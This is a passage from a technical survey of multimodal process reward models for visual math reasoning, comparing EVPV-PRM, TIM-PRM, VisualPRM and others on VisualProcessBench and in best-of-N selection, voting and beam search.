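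The MathVerse result is surprising because a method that checks visual claims should do especially well on a vision-only benchmark. But the difference may not come from the scorers. The VisualPRM scores again match the published ones, while EVPV prompts the policy model to write solutions in a new format, with a visual claim for each step. The two scorers therefore probably ranked different solutions, and the new prompt could have changed the policy model's accuracy. Majority voting on EVPV's candidates would help settle this, but Wang, Guan and colleagues don't report it.

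Their comparison of ranking rules roughly indicates how much the gate contributes. One rule ranks solutions by the share of steps with a positive reward. It ignores the gate because it uses only the signs of the rewards. For the three policy models, this rule is 0.7 to 1.0 points less accurate than the geometric mean. The geometric mean also uses the scorer's confidence, which accounts for part of that difference, so the gate itself probably adds less than a point.

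### Incomplete claims and wrong facts

EVPV relies on the policy model to report its own visual claims. If candidate B declared "null" for its first step, the check would miss the misreading and B would keep its score of 0.90 under either tolerance. In a hand-checked sample of 1,780 steps, policy models failed to declare a visual fact for 5.9% of the steps that needed one. The rate was 10.6% for the 8-billion-parameter model and 1.2% for the 38-billion-parameter one, which may help explain why EVPV works better with the larger model. *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models* (Min, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) avoids self-reporting by having the scorer find the image claims in the solution.

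Another limit is that one reliability value covers the whole solution. With the 5% tolerance, B's false claim about the 9 also mutes its second step, even though that step's own visual claim is true. One unsupported claim has a large effect even in a longer solution. If the other claims each have a support value of 0.95, the gate is 0.01 with five claims, 0.07 with ten and 0.44 with 20. Wang, Guan and colleagues propose a separate reliability value for each step as future work.

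The fact list also contains errors. Annotators checked it on 534 questions and found that 82% of the listed facts were right and 92% of the needed facts were included. Only 74% of the listed facts about relations were right.

A clear claim with no match gets a support value of 0, even if it is true. The extractor finds about 90% of the numbers needed. If its omissions are independent, it will list all three readings in a flawless three-reading solution with probability 0.9³, or 73%. About a quarter of such solutions would therefore have their image-dependent scores cut almost to neutral. Differences in wording can have the same effect, because the matching procedure compares words and "vertical leg" shares none with "segment AB".

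Sharing one list among all candidates reduces the problem, because every solution that cites a missing fact loses support. But the ranking can favour solutions that leave out facts, because declaring fewer facts gives them fewer chances to fail.

### Asking about the image during verification

TIM-PRM checks the image step by step instead of preparing a list in advance. For each step, it writes a short plan and can send a question about the image to a second VLM, normally Qwen3-VL-30B. It then writes an analysis and labels the step correct, neutral or incorrect.

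Kuang and colleagues argue that a VLM's answers tend to agree with claims in its prompt, so they train TIM-PRM to generate open questions. For candidate B, the question should be "What is the length of the vertical leg?" rather than "Is its length 9?" The second VLM receives the question but not the solution, so B's 9 cannot influence its answer, though this VLM could still misread the badly printed 8.

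The evidence that these questions improve accuracy is weak. The 8-billion-parameter TIM-PRM has a macro-F1 of 61.7 on VisualProcessBench, while Qwen3-VL-8B, the model it was trained from, scores 61.1. The 2-billion-parameter version improves much more, from 51.1 to 60.3. But it reaches 58.6 when a 2-billion-parameter VLM answers the questions, so most of its gain doesn't depend on a stronger model reading the image. Giving solutions with errors ten times the weight in training adds 3.6 points, about twice the gain from replacing the 2-billion-parameter VLM with the 30-billion-parameter one. Kuang and colleagues don't report results for a version trained without the questions.

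TIM-PRM has a clearer advantage at finding a solution's first wrong step. Its F1 on this task is 26.4, compared with 17.2 for untrained Qwen3-VL-8B, 14.4 for MM-PRM and 9.9 for VisualPRM. All four scores are low. TIM-PRM generates a question on 21.6% of correct steps and 20.4% of incorrect ones, so it does not check more often when a step is wrong.

TIM-PRM and EVPV-PRM are difficult to compare on accuracy because their papers treat neutral steps differently. Kuang and colleagues, who introduced TIM-PRM, count these steps as correct, whereas Wang, Gao and colleagues exclude them. EVPV-PRM has the higher published macro-F1, at 67.46 against 61.7 for TIM-PRM. However, VisualPRM scores only 55.9 in Kuang and colleagues' own run, compared with its published 62.0. The two models' leads over VisualPRM in their own papers are similar, at 5.8 points for TIM-PRM and 5.5 for EVPV-PRM.

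EVPV probably needs much less computation. Solutions in VisualProcessBench have 9.4 steps on average, so TIM-PRM would generate about two questions per solution, or about 16 when choosing among eight solutions. EVPV extracts its facts once for all eight, although the policy model must write extra text declaring its claims. Wang, Guan and colleagues compare the two methods by counting model calls and assume that each step judgment takes the same time. This understates the difference, because TIM-PRM writes a plan and an analysis for every step, while EVPV-PRM returns only a probability. Neither paper reports measured running times.

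## Testing whether the scorer finds wrong steps

Most of the step-accuracy figures above come from VisualProcessBench, the human-labelled test set that Wang, Gao and colleagues released with VisualPRM. It has become the standard test for multimodal PRMs, although papers make different choices that affect the scores.

### What the annotators labelled

The test set has 2,866 solutions with 26,950 steps. The questions come from MathVerse (1,026), MathVision (712), DynaMath (570), WeMath (291) and MMMU (267). Four VLMs wrote the solutions: GPT-4o (870), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (865), QvQ-72B-Preview (825) and InternVL2.5-78B (306).

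The annotators all had at least a university degree. They saw the image, the question, the reference answer and the solution, and marked each step correct, incorrect or neutral. A neutral step contains no reasoning and adds no information, such as "Let me help you find the range". The annotators marked 16,585 steps correct, 7,691 incorrect and 2,674 neutral. Scores normally exclude neutral steps, which leaves 24,276 steps.

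The researchers reviewed about 30 of the roughly 300 solutions in each batch. This catches careless labeling but can easily miss occasional slips. If 2% of a batch's solutions contained a wrong label, a random sample of 30 would miss all of them about 55% of the time. The paper doesn't report how often two annotators gave the same step the same label.

One of the paper's examples seems to contain such a slip. A table lists house sales in eight cities, and the task is to find the range. The solution subtracts the lowest value, 81, from the highest, 97, to get 16. This looks right, yet the annotators marked all four steps after the introduction incorrect, including the one that defines a range as the maximum minus the minimum.

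A scorer has to find every incorrect step, not just the first. Wang, Gao and colleagues chose this rule because newer models sometimes notice a mistake and correct it, so the steps after an error can be right. Their examples suggest that annotators judged later steps partly independently of earlier errors. One problem asks for the digits 2, 3, 4 and 5 to be arranged into two numbers with the largest possible sum, and the solution wrongly picks 54 and 32. The annotators marked that choice incorrect but marked 54 + 32 = 86 correct. But when another solution misread where a parabola crosses the x-axis, they marked the comparison based on those roots incorrect.

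Candidate B's use of the Pythagorean theorem falls between these two cases. A scorer trained on URSA's labels, which count every step after an error as wrong, would lose points whenever the annotators accepted a later step.

The labels also don't record the type of error. Wang, Guan and colleagues found that misreadings of the image are the main type in this test set, but the overall result doesn't show how many of them a scorer caught.

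### Working out macro-F1

About 68% of the non-neutral steps are correct, so a scorer that approves everything has an accuracy of 68%. Macro-F1 is meant to prevent this. For each class, correct and incorrect, it combines precision (the share of steps given that label that deserve it) with recall (the share of steps deserving that label that get it):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

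Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores on correct and incorrect steps. A scorer that calls every step correct has a precision of 16,585/24,276, or 68.3%, and a recall of 100% on correct steps, so its F1 there is 81.2. Its F1 on incorrect steps is 0 because it finds none of them, so its macro-F1 is 40.6.

| Scorer | F1, correct steps | F1, incorrect steps | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls every step correct | 81.2 | 0 | 40.6 |
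| Tosses a fair coin | 57.7 | 38.8 | 48.3 |
| Guesses "correct" 68.3% of the time | 68.3 | 31.7 | 50.0 |
| InternVL2.5-8B, prompted as a judge | 76.8 | 19.2 | 48.0 |

Wang, Gao and colleagues give random guessing a score of 50.0, which matches a guesser that knows how common correct steps are. InternVL2.5-8B scores lower, about the same as flipping a coin for each step. If its two F1 scores were calculated over all the steps pooled together, they imply that it flagged about 3,100 steps as incorrect, and only about 1,000 of them were. It therefore caught about 14% of the errors, and about a third of its flags were right, hardly more than if it had flagged steps at random.

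### The published scores

The table lists overall scores and the date of the paper that reports each one. For models tested in several papers, it gives the earliest result.

| Scorer | Reported | Macro-F1 | Setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| VRPRM | 2026 revision | 69.2 | Reads the whole solution and writes an analysis |
| EVPV-PRM | March 2026 | 67.5 | Cutoff 0.5, receives extracted facts |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2026 | 67.1 | Prompted judge |
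| RelPRM | November 2026 | 66.2 | Cutoff 0.8 |
| Athena-PRM | June 2025 | 65.9 | 7B PRM |
| BetaPRM, best of four base models | May 2026 | 62.9 | Cutoff chosen for each model |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | March 2025 | 62.3 | Prompted judge |
| BayesianPRM | October 2026 | 62.2 | Trained on VisualPRM400K v1.1 |
| VisualPRM | March 2025 | 62.0 | Cutoff 0.85 |
| Qwen-VL-PRM-3B | September 2025 | 61.9 | Cutoff 0.5 |
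| TIM-PRM-8B | November 2025 | 61.7 | Can query a second VLM, neutral steps count as correct |
| GPT-4o | March 2025 | 60.3 | Prompted judge |
| Qwen-VL-PRM-7B | September 2025 | 58.6 | Cutoff 0.5 |

BayesianPRM, from *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026), scores 1.4 points higher than BetaPRM and 2.4 points higher than an ordinary PRM in that paper's own comparison. The strongest general VLM in any of these papers is Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model. None of the papers tests the frontier models of late 2026, which would probably score higher.

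Small differences between scores in the table mean little. With 24,276 steps, the standard error of a scorer's accuracy is about 0.3 points if every step is independent, and about 0.9 if the steps in each solution are either all judged correctly or all judged incorrectly. The actual standard error is between these values, and that of macro-F1 should be similar, so VisualPRM, Qwen-VL-PRM-3B and TIM-PRM are effectively tied.

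#### The cutoff

Researchers have to pick a cutoff to turn a probability into a verdict, and that choice alone can greatly change a scorer's results. Suppose a scorer gives every correct step 0.9 and every incorrect step 0.6. Its macro-F1 is 100 with a cutoff of 0.8 but only 40.6 with a cutoff of 0.5, because every step is then labeled correct.

Real scorers are less extreme but still tend to score steps too high. Ong and colleagues used a cutoff of 0.5, as did Wang, Guan and colleagues. Gui and colleagues used 0.8 for RelPRM, and Chen and colleagues give 0.85 as VisualPRM's official cutoff. Li and colleagues chose a separate cutoff for each model. Choosing the cutoff on the test steps gives a scorer a small unfair advantage, and a fixed cutoff of 0.5 puts one that scores too high at a disadvantage.

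#### Extra evidence and different prompts

Some scorers also get more information than others. VRPRM reads the whole solution before it judges any step. EVPV-PRM receives extracted facts, and it only matches VisualPRM without them. These are legitimate design choices, but they mean that the table compares whole systems and can't show which training method is best.

A prompted judge's score depends on how the prompt is worded. GPT-4o mini scores 57.9 in Wang, Gao and colleagues' run and 53.6 in Wang, Guan and colleagues'. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scores 60.5 and 57.2 in the same two runs. A difference of three or four points between a prompted judge and a trained PRM could therefore come from the prompt.

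VisualPRM's score varies less when researchers follow the same protocol. Chen and colleagues reran the model with the official code and got 62.2. Kuang and colleagues got a lower score using a different rule for neutral steps.

The name of the metric also varies, and Li and colleagues and the BayesianPRM paper call their overall figure micro-F1. BetaPRM's overall figures are probably comparable with the rest, because they are close to the average of its macro-F1 scores on the five sources. If they were actually micro-F1, which is the same as accuracy when each step has two possible labels, a scorer that approves everything would score 68.3 and beat every BetaPRM model.

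#### Scores by source

Wang, Gao and colleagues break the results down by the benchmark that supplied the questions.

| Judge | MMMU | MathVision | MathVerse | DynaMath | WeMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.3 | 60.2 | 59.7 | 59.0 | 63.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 58.5 | 60.1 | 62.8 | 66.7 | 58.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 59.2 | 59.0 | 59.7 | 62.9 | 62.3 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 52.0 | 51.7 | 53.7 | 50.8 | 52.5 |
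| VisualPRM | 58.5 | 62.1 | 61.0 | 62.7 | 61.8 |

VisualPRM, with 8 billion parameters, is about as good at finding wrong steps as a prompted model nine times its size. It does worst on MMMU, where many steps depend on college-level subject knowledge.

This paper is a better source for the baseline figures than later ones. Ong and colleagues and Chen and colleagues copied some of its rows without reordering the numbers to match their own column headings. GPT-4o's 56.3 is its MMMU score, but it appears under MathVision in one paper and DynaMath in the other. The overall scores are unaffected.

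### Does a better score predict better selection?

Developers could use this benchmark to pick a scorer and skip best-of-N tests, which take more compute, if the scorers that were best at finding wrong steps were also best at choosing good solutions. Wang, Gao and colleagues measured both abilities for several scorers. The last column gives accuracy when each scorer chooses among eight solutions from InternVL2.5-8B, averaged over seven benchmarks. The average is 32.8 when the model gives a single answer and no scorer is used.

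| Scorer | Macro-F1 on steps | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B, prompted | 48.0 | 33.2 |
| Random guessing | 50.0 | 33.0 |
| InternVL2.5-78B, prompted | 52.6 | 34.2 |
| PRM with advantage targets | 55.0 | 37.4 |
| PRM trained up to the first error | 61.6 | 40.6 |
| VisualPRM | 62.0 | 41.1 |

The two measures rise together over this wide range. A scorer that judges steps no better than chance is also useless for selection. The two InternVL2.5 judges approve most steps, so most solutions get similar scores, which leaves little basis for choosing between them.

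Li and colleagues' results show the same pattern at the low end. Before any PRM training, their four base models had F1 scores of 48 to 52, and using them for best-of-16 selection changed accuracy by −1.2 to +1.7 points compared with a single answer. Ordinary PRM training raised both measures sharply.

But the link is weak among trained PRMs. The next table shows what changed when Li and colleagues replaced each ordinary PRM with a BetaPRM built on the same base model.

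| Base model | Change in F1 | Change in best-of-16 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-14B | 0.0 | +1.3 |
| InternVL3-8B | +1.2 | +1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | +0.7 | +2.7 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | −0.6 | +3.4 |

The largest improvement in selection came with the only drop in F1. Across all eight trained PRMs in that study, the correlation between F1 and the selection gain is about 0.34, too weak to mean much with eight data points. This is partly because BetaPRM's F1 depends only on its predicted success rate, while its selection rule also uses its estimate of how reliable that prediction is.

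The comparisons in earlier sections vary just as much. Ong and colleagues' smaller scorer is better at judging steps but slightly worse at selection. Reinforcement learning raised VRPRM's selection accuracy by more than three times as many points as its F1.

The two measures can diverge for at least three reasons. First, selection needs no cutoff, so the imaginary scorer that gives correct steps 0.9 and incorrect ones 0.6 always ranks an error-free solution above a flawed one by mean score, even when its F1 is 40.6. Second, F1 counts every wrong step, so a solution with six wrong steps counts six times as much as a solution with one, whereas for selection it can be enough to detect one error in each flawed solution. Third, a scorer can help selection by predicting which solutions will reach a correct answer without identifying which step is wrong, as the text-only comparison between human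 and Monte Carlo labels suggested.

VisualProcessBench is useful for rejecting scorers that perform close to chance. When two trained PRMs have F1 scores within a few points of each other, only a best-of-N test with the intended policy model can show which one selects better solutions. The F1 score itself matters more if the scorer has to show people where a solution went wrong.

### Other tests

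*MPBench* (2025) treats finding the first error and finding all errors as separate tasks, while VisualProcessBench combines them. Its score is a weighted sum of an F1 for detecting errors and an ordinary F1. It also tests whether a scorer can pick the best answer and guide a search through possible next steps.

*VLRMBench* (2025), by Ruan, Yuan and colleagues, has 12 tasks and 12,634 questions that test step checking, written critiques and judgements of whole answers. GPT-4o got only 76.0% on one of its yes/no tasks, where guessing would give 50%. *ProJudge* (2025) is closer in design to VisualProcessBench but covers four scientific disciplines. Experts labelled 50,118 steps in 2,400 solutions and recorded the type of each error with an explanation. Open models did much worse than proprietary ones. A fourth benchmark, *ViLBench* (2025), collects questions for which step-level feedback should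 be especially useful.

The tests described earlier, which alter image descriptions and visual relations, are more informative about perception errors specifically than any of these overall scores.

### Checking a scorer on one's own data

A developer whose problems or policy model differ from those in VisualProcessBench can run a small version of the test:

1. Sample about 150 solutions from the policy model that the scorer will judge. At VisualProcessBench's averages, these would contain about 1,400 steps, of which 400 are incorrect.
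2. Label each step correct, neutral, a perception error or a reasoning error. Decide beforehand how to treat valid steps that follow a mistake, such as candidate B's second step. Have a second person label some of the same steps to see how often the two agree.
3. Choose the cutoff on half of the solutions. On the other half, report F1 for correct and incorrect steps separately, along with the share of each error type that the scorer catches.
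4. Remove the image, keep the same cutoff and score the second half again.

One person working at the pace of VisualProcessBench's annotators can do the labelling in about two days. If the two error types are equally common, the second half will contain about 100 of each. The standard error of the share of each type that the scorer catches is then at most about 5 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish a scorer that catches half of the misreadings from one that catches a quarter.

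A scorer should catch far fewer perception errors when the image is removed. If it catches almost as many, it was probably relying on the wording of the step or on contradictions in the text. EVPV-PRM's macro-F1 falls to the level of random guessing without the image and the extracted facts, which shows that it depends on visual evidence. Some scorers may instead flag nearly every step when the image is missing, which would raise the share of errors caught but sharply lower the F1 on correct steps.

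## Choosing among sampled solutions

Best-of-N selection is the most common use of multimodal PRMs. Selecting with a PRM nearly always beats taking a single answer, but so do majority voting and ORMs, which need no step labels. A PRM's lead over these simpler methods is usually a few points, and in some experiments it disappears.

The policy model writes N solutions, the PRM scores their steps, and an aggregation rule combines each solution's step scores into one number for ranking. For VisualPRM, N is normally 8 and the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each word, is 0.7. Researchers use the reference answer only afterwards, to check whether the chosen solution is right.

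### Combining step scores

Suppose two solutions have four steps each. The first has scores of 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.40, and the second has 0.70, 0.75, 0.70 and 0.75.

| Rule | First solution | Second solution | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.81 | 0.73 | First |
| Minimum | 0.40 | 0.70 | Second |
| Maximum | 0.95 | 0.75 | First |
| Product | 0.34 | 0.28 | First |
| Mean odds, the average of p/(1 − p) | 14.4 | 2.7 | First |

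If the last step contains a real mistake, taking the minimum correctly rejects the first solution. If the step is correct and its score of 0.40 is too low, the other rules lead to a better choice.

With a perfect scorer, the minimum step score would be a natural way to rank solutions, because one wrong step is enough to make a solution wrong. But the minimum is very sensitive to the mistakes real scorers make. If a scorer wrongly gives low scores to 5% of correct steps, a correct ten-step solution has a 40% chance of containing at least one such step. The mean falls by only 0.1 when one of ten scores drops from 1 to 0, but it falls just as little when the step is actually wrong.

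The minimum and the product also tend to fall as a solution gets longer. Ten steps with scores of 0.95 have a product of 0.60, the same as four steps with scores of 0.88. Mean odds depends mostly on scores close to 1, so in practice it behaves much like the maximum. For example, a score of 0.99 has odds of 99, while a score of 0.90 has odds of 9.

### Which rule works best

Wang, Gao and colleagues found that VisualPRM worked best when solutions were ranked by their mean step score, with 41.1% accuracy over seven benchmarks. The minimum reached 40.4% and the maximum 35.9%. For MM-PRM, tested on 500 school problems, the maximum did best with 43.4%, followed by the mean with 43.0% and the minimum with 37.4%.

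The training labels may explain why the maximum step score works so badly for VisualPRM and so well for MM-PRM. VisualPRM's hard labels count almost any opening step as correct, and Wang, Gao and colleagues found that most solutions have an early step that scores close to 1, so the maximum barely distinguishes good solutions from bad ones. With MM-PRM's soft labels, scores on a hard question should start out modest and approach 1 only if the solution is getting close to the right answer.

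The comparison of soft and hard labels in *MM-PRM* partly fits this explanation. Hard labels lowered accuracy by 7.8 points when solutions were chosen by their maximum step score. But they lowered it slightly more when solutions were chosen by their mean step score, so high scores on opening steps can't be the only cause.

The paper also reports results for five policy models on five benchmarks. The table gives average accuracy with 16 solutions per question. MM-Policy is the fine-tuned version of InternVL2.5-8B that generated the PRM's training solutions.

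| Policy model | Random pick | Minimum | Product | Mean | Maximum | Mean odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-Policy | 35.4 | 39.7 | 40.8 | 41.0 | 41.8 | 41.6 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 27.0 | 29.8 | 28.0 | 35.1 | 35.4 | 35.7 |
| InternVL2.5-26B | 32.2 | 36.6 | 34.4 | 38.7 | 38.2 | 39.4 |
| InternVL2.5-38B | 43.2 | 45.2 | 44.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 | 48.4 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 44.9 | 46.9 | 47.7 | 48.9 | 48.4 | 48.9 |

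The mean, maximum and mean odds score within 1.2 points of each other for every policy model. The minimum and product are less reliable, and with InternVL2.5-8B they sometimes do worse than picking at random. On OlympiadBench, a random pick from this model's solutions is right 5.2% of the time, compared with 2.7% for the minimum, 2.0% for the product and 15.3% for the mean. The minimum and product both favour short solutions, so they may fail because this model often gives short, wrong answers to very hard questions, but *MM-PRM* doesn't report the solution lengths needed to check this.

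Comparing rules for combining step scores takes almost no extra compute, because every rule uses the same scores. The mean is a sensible default, since it performs well for both VisualPRM and MM-PRM.

### Gains over a single answer

VisualPRM has 8 billion parameters, but it improves the results of policy models almost ten times its size. The table shows average accuracy over seven benchmarks.

| Policy model | One answer | Best-of-8 with VisualPRM | Gain |
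|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-V2.6 | 29.5 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 41.4 | 45.1 | 3.7 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 32.8 | 41.2 | 8.4 |
| InternVL2.5-26B | 36.9 | 45.8 | 8.9 |
| InternVL2.5-38B | 44.4 | 50.7 | 6.3 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 46.0 | 51.9 | 5.9 |

Gains vary widely between benchmarks. For InternVL2.5-78B, they range from 0.7 points on MMMU to 12.1 on DynaMath.

VisualPRM also raises InternVL2.5-8B's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of text-only competition problems, from 56.8% to 66.2%. Some of its benefit on multimodal benchmarks therefore probably comes from catching errors unrelated to the image.

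The most striking gain in *MM-PRM* is on OlympiadBench, where MM-Policy's accuracy rises from 15.41% to 24.00%. The PRM was trained only on school problems, so OlympiadBench tests it on harder material, but the test appears to be small. The PRM scores in the main results are all multiples of 1/150, which suggests that there are 150 questions. The gain would then be about 13 questions, and the standard error of the 24.00% figure would be about 3.5 points. The 38- and 78-billion-parameter policy models gain 3.1 and 3.7 points, which is too little to be sure of with so few questions.

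The baseline in *MM-PRM* is a random pick from the same 16 solutions. The paper does not include majority voting or an ORM as a baseline, so readers can't tell from its results how much of the improvement depends on step scores.

### Majority voting and outcome reward models

Wang, Gao and colleagues compared VisualPRM with an ORM trained on nearly the same data. For the ORM, they merged each solution's steps into one and replaced the step labels with a single label. The table gives average accuracy with InternVL2.5-8B as the policy model.

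| Solutions sampled (N) | Majority voting | ORM | VisualPRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 38.8 | 39.7 | 41.2 |
| 16 | 39.8 | 39.3 | 42.0 |
| 32 | 41.0 | 40.0 | 42.7 |
| 64 | 40.9 | 40.4 | 43.5 |
| 128 | 40.9 | 39.7 | 44.0 |

With eight solutions, majority voting gains 6.0 points over a single answer. VisualPRM gains 8.4, which is 2.4 more than voting and 1.5 more than the ORM. With 128 solutions, VisualPRM's lead grows to 3.1 points over voting and 4.3 over the ORM.

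Majority voting and ORMs stop improving for different reasons. As N grows, majority voting settles on the policy model's most common answer, even if that answer comes from a repeated misreading. An ORM can find a rare correct solution, but more samples also include more wrong solutions that get high scores. If one wrong solution in 50 gets a high score, the chance that at least one does is 15% among eight wrong solutions and 92% among 128. PRMs face the same problem, though VisualPRM was still improving at 128 samples.

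A PRM can also reduce the number of samples needed. VisualPRM with eight solutions does slightly better than voting with 32. With MiniCPM-V2.6 as the policy model, VisualPRM reaches 37.5% accuracy with eight solutions, while voting reaches 35.5% with 128. Voting does better only on DynaMath with 128 solutions from InternVL2.5-8B, where it scores 22.6% and VisualPRM scores 19.4%.

VisualPRM's lead over voting may be smaller than this. Gui and colleagues later found a lead of only 0.7 points when choosing among eight solutions.

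URSA's results are similar. When choosing among eight solutions from URSA-8B, its PRM averages 59.6% over six benchmarks, compared with 57.5% for majority voting and 57.4% for an ORM. The PRM's average lead over voting is also about 2.1 points for a second policy model, AtomThink-EMOVA. For URSA-8B, the lead is largest on MathVerse, at 4.1 points, and between 1.2 and 2.0 points on the other five benchmarks.

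The lead over the ORM is less informative because the ORM in the URSA paper is InternVL2.5-8B, a general VLM that wasn't trained as a scorer. The comparison can't separate the benefit of step labels from the benefit of training a scorer at all.

*PRM-BAS* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides a better comparison between two scorers, one trained only on the outcomes of complete solutions and the other on both outcomes and intermediate steps. When choosing among eight solutions, the scorer trained with step labels averaged 61.5% over four benchmarks, and the outcome-only scorer averaged 59.8%. This 1.7-point gap is close to VisualPRM's 1.5-point lead over its matched ORM. However, removing the intermediate steps also reduced the amount of training data, which may account for part of the gap.

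### One score for the whole solution

The results of Ong and colleagues are less favourable to step scores. They tested three ways of using the same PRMs:

- In step averaging, the PRM scores each step of a complete solution, and the mean ranks the solutions.
- In one-shot scoring, the PRM treats the complete solution as a single step and gives it one score.
- In greedy search, the policy model proposes several versions of the next step, and the PRM picks one before the policy model continues.

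The table shows average accuracy over MMMU, MathVista, PuzzleVQA and AlgoPuzzleVQA. In cells with two figures, the first is for the 3-billion-parameter PRM and the second for the 7-billion-parameter one.

| Method | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Gemma3-12B | Gemma3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 50.2 | 47.7 | 51.3 |
| Step averaging | 52.7 / 51.0 | 52.2 / 52.7 | 57.7 / 57.5 |
| Greedy search | 51.3 / 51.7 | 51.9 / 52.1 | 56.9 / 58.9 |
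| One-shot scoring | 54.2 / 54.6 | 54.5 / 55.9 | 59.7 / 59.6 |
| Majority voting | 53.5 | 53.2 | 59.7 |

One-shot scoring beats step averaging in all six comparisons, usually by 2 to 3 points. It also beats majority voting for the two smaller policy models and ties with it for Gemma3-27B. Step averaging, the standard way to use a PRM, does worse than majority voting every time.

Ong and colleagues found that averaging step scores gave wrong solutions scores that were too high, and they suspect the cause was a shortage of incorrect steps in their training data. Averaging also dilutes errors, so a solution with one step scored 0.1 and three scored 0.9 still averages 0.7. Their training data seems to leave out the steps after a solution's first error, which may add to the problem because those steps still count in the mean.

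One-shot scoring uses the PRM as an outcome reward model (ORM), but the model was still trained on step labels. The result is therefore evidence against averaging step scores, but not against training on step labels. A developer could train on step labels and still give each solution a single score.

The advantage of one-shot scoring may be specific to these PRMs. When Ong and colleagues ran VisualPRM with both methods, the overall results differed by at most about 1.2 points for each of four policy models.

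VisualPRM produced smaller gains in tests by Ong and colleagues than in the original tests. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the policy model, Wang, Gao and colleagues reported gains over a single answer of 3.6 points on MMMU, 2.5 on MathVista and 5.9 on MathVision. Ong and colleagues found gains of 2.1, 0.3 and 1.5 points, respectively, with step averaging. They prompted the policy model to describe the image before reasoning, so VisualPRM had to score solutions in a format unlike its training data.

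Greedy search had the lowest accuracy of the three PRM methods in four of the six comparisons and beat step averaging in the other two. It sometimes did worse than taking a single answer. With the 3-billion-parameter PRM, it lowered Gemma3-27B's accuracy on MMMU from 63.0% to 60.2%. Once the search accepts a bad step, it can't go back, so every later step builds on the mistake.

Ong and colleagues argue that PRMs unlock hidden reasoning ability in larger models. On PuzzleVQA, their 7-billion-parameter PRM raises Gemma3-27B's accuracy from 50.8% to 67.6%, but majority voting, which needs no scorer, raises it to 69.8%. On many puzzles where a single attempt failed, the model was already reaching the right answer more often than any other.

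ViLBench compared outcome scoring with step scoring, using general VLMs as the scorers, and found neither consistently better across tasks. Those VLMs had no special training as PRMs, so the result provides little evidence about VisualPRM or URSA. It does suggest that asking a general model to judge each step isn't enough to improve selection.

### Weighting the votes

PRM-weighted voting combines voting and scoring. Each solution counts as a vote for its final answer, weighted by the solution's score, and the answer with the highest total wins.

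In the earlier triangle example, four misread solutions end in 29.25π, three solutions are correct and one ends in 100π. If the PRM gives each correct solution 0.9, each misread one 0.8 and the last one 0.2, 29.25π wins the weighted vote over the correct answer by 3.2 to 2.7, although best-of-8 would choose a correct solution. If the misread solutions score 0.5 instead, the correct answer wins by 2.7 to 2.0.

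Weighted voting is safer when a scorer makes an isolated mistake. If the PRM gave the solution ending in 100π a score of 0.95, best-of-8 would choose it, but the weighted vote would not. But when most scores are similar, weighting gives nearly the same result as an ordinary majority vote.

VisualSPARK, a 2026 PRM that writes out its reasons before judging a step, seems to have added nothing to majority voting on free-form problems. *Auditable Step Verification for Vision-Language Reasoning* (Ghasemlou) evaluated it on 77,680 solutions to problems from MathVista, MathVerse, MathVision and MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU. On 7,980 free-form problems, weighted voting was 5.26 points more accurate than a single answer. This was 98.6% of the gain from majority voting, which implies that majority voting was more accurate by about 0.07 points, or six problems.

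VisualSPARK has a macro-F1 of 81.3 at judging held-out steps, but using its scores in the vote did not improve the results. A scorer can separate right steps from wrong ones well overall and still fail on the questions where the majority is wrong, which are the only ones where it can improve on voting. These questions may also be the hardest to judge, because a mistake that most solutions share is likely to look plausible.

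### Searching while solutions are unfinished

Best-of-N generates every solution in full, including those that go wrong in the first line. Beam search instead extends a limited number of partial solutions, called the beam, and uses the PRM to drop the least promising ones along the way.

Hu and colleagues shrink the beam during the search. They divide solutions into segments of 30 tokens rather than logical steps, and train the PRM to predict the chance that a partial solution will end in the right answer. The beam size at segment t is

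bₜ = max(b₀ − kt, ε)

with b₀ = 12, k = 1 and ε = 2. Each partial solution normally gets one continuation per segment. The search therefore starts 12 solutions and drops the one with the lowest score after each segment until two remain.

For a solution of ten segments, the search generates 12 + 11 + … + 3 = 75 segments, compared with 80 for best-of-8 and ten for a single answer. Across eight benchmarks, it used 7.2 to 8.7 times as many tokens as a single answer.

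The large initial beam allows for errors in early scores. Hu and colleagues found that the PRM's training loss was highest for the first segments, when there is little text to score. Success rates also varied most at that stage, so a wrong choice there could substantially reduce the chance of a correct solution.

The search raised the average accuracy of Qwen2-VL-7B from 51.2% to 59.6%, and that of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 59.6% to 64.2%. The next table compares the search with methods that require similar computation, using Qwen2-VL-7B on four of the benchmarks. The model averages 53.8% on these four when it generates a single answer.

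| Scorer's training labels | Best-of-8 | Greedy search, eight candidates | Shrinking beam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes only | 59.8 | 55.1 | 58.1 |
| Outcomes and steps | 61.5 | 61.2 | 62.4 |

With step labels, the shrinking-beam search beats best-of-8 by 0.9 points. The advantage comes mainly from ChartQA, a set of questions about charts. On MathVista, best-of-8 is 0.2 points ahead. Hu and colleagues don't compare the search with majority voting.

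Step labels have a larger effect than the choice of search method. They add 1.7 points to best-of-8, 4.3 to the shrinking beam and 6.1 to greedy search. The gains are larger for the two search methods, which makes sense because a scorer trained only on complete solutions has not been trained to score unfinished ones. With such a scorer, both search methods do worse than best-of-8.

Greedy search works much better here than it did for Ong and colleagues. One likely reason is that Hu and colleagues' training data contains several candidates for the same next segment, each with its own success rate, so the PRM practised the choice it has to make during the search. They also used a ranking loss that penalizes the PRM for scoring a worse candidate above a better one:

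loss = −log σ(r̂ₘ − r̂ₙ)

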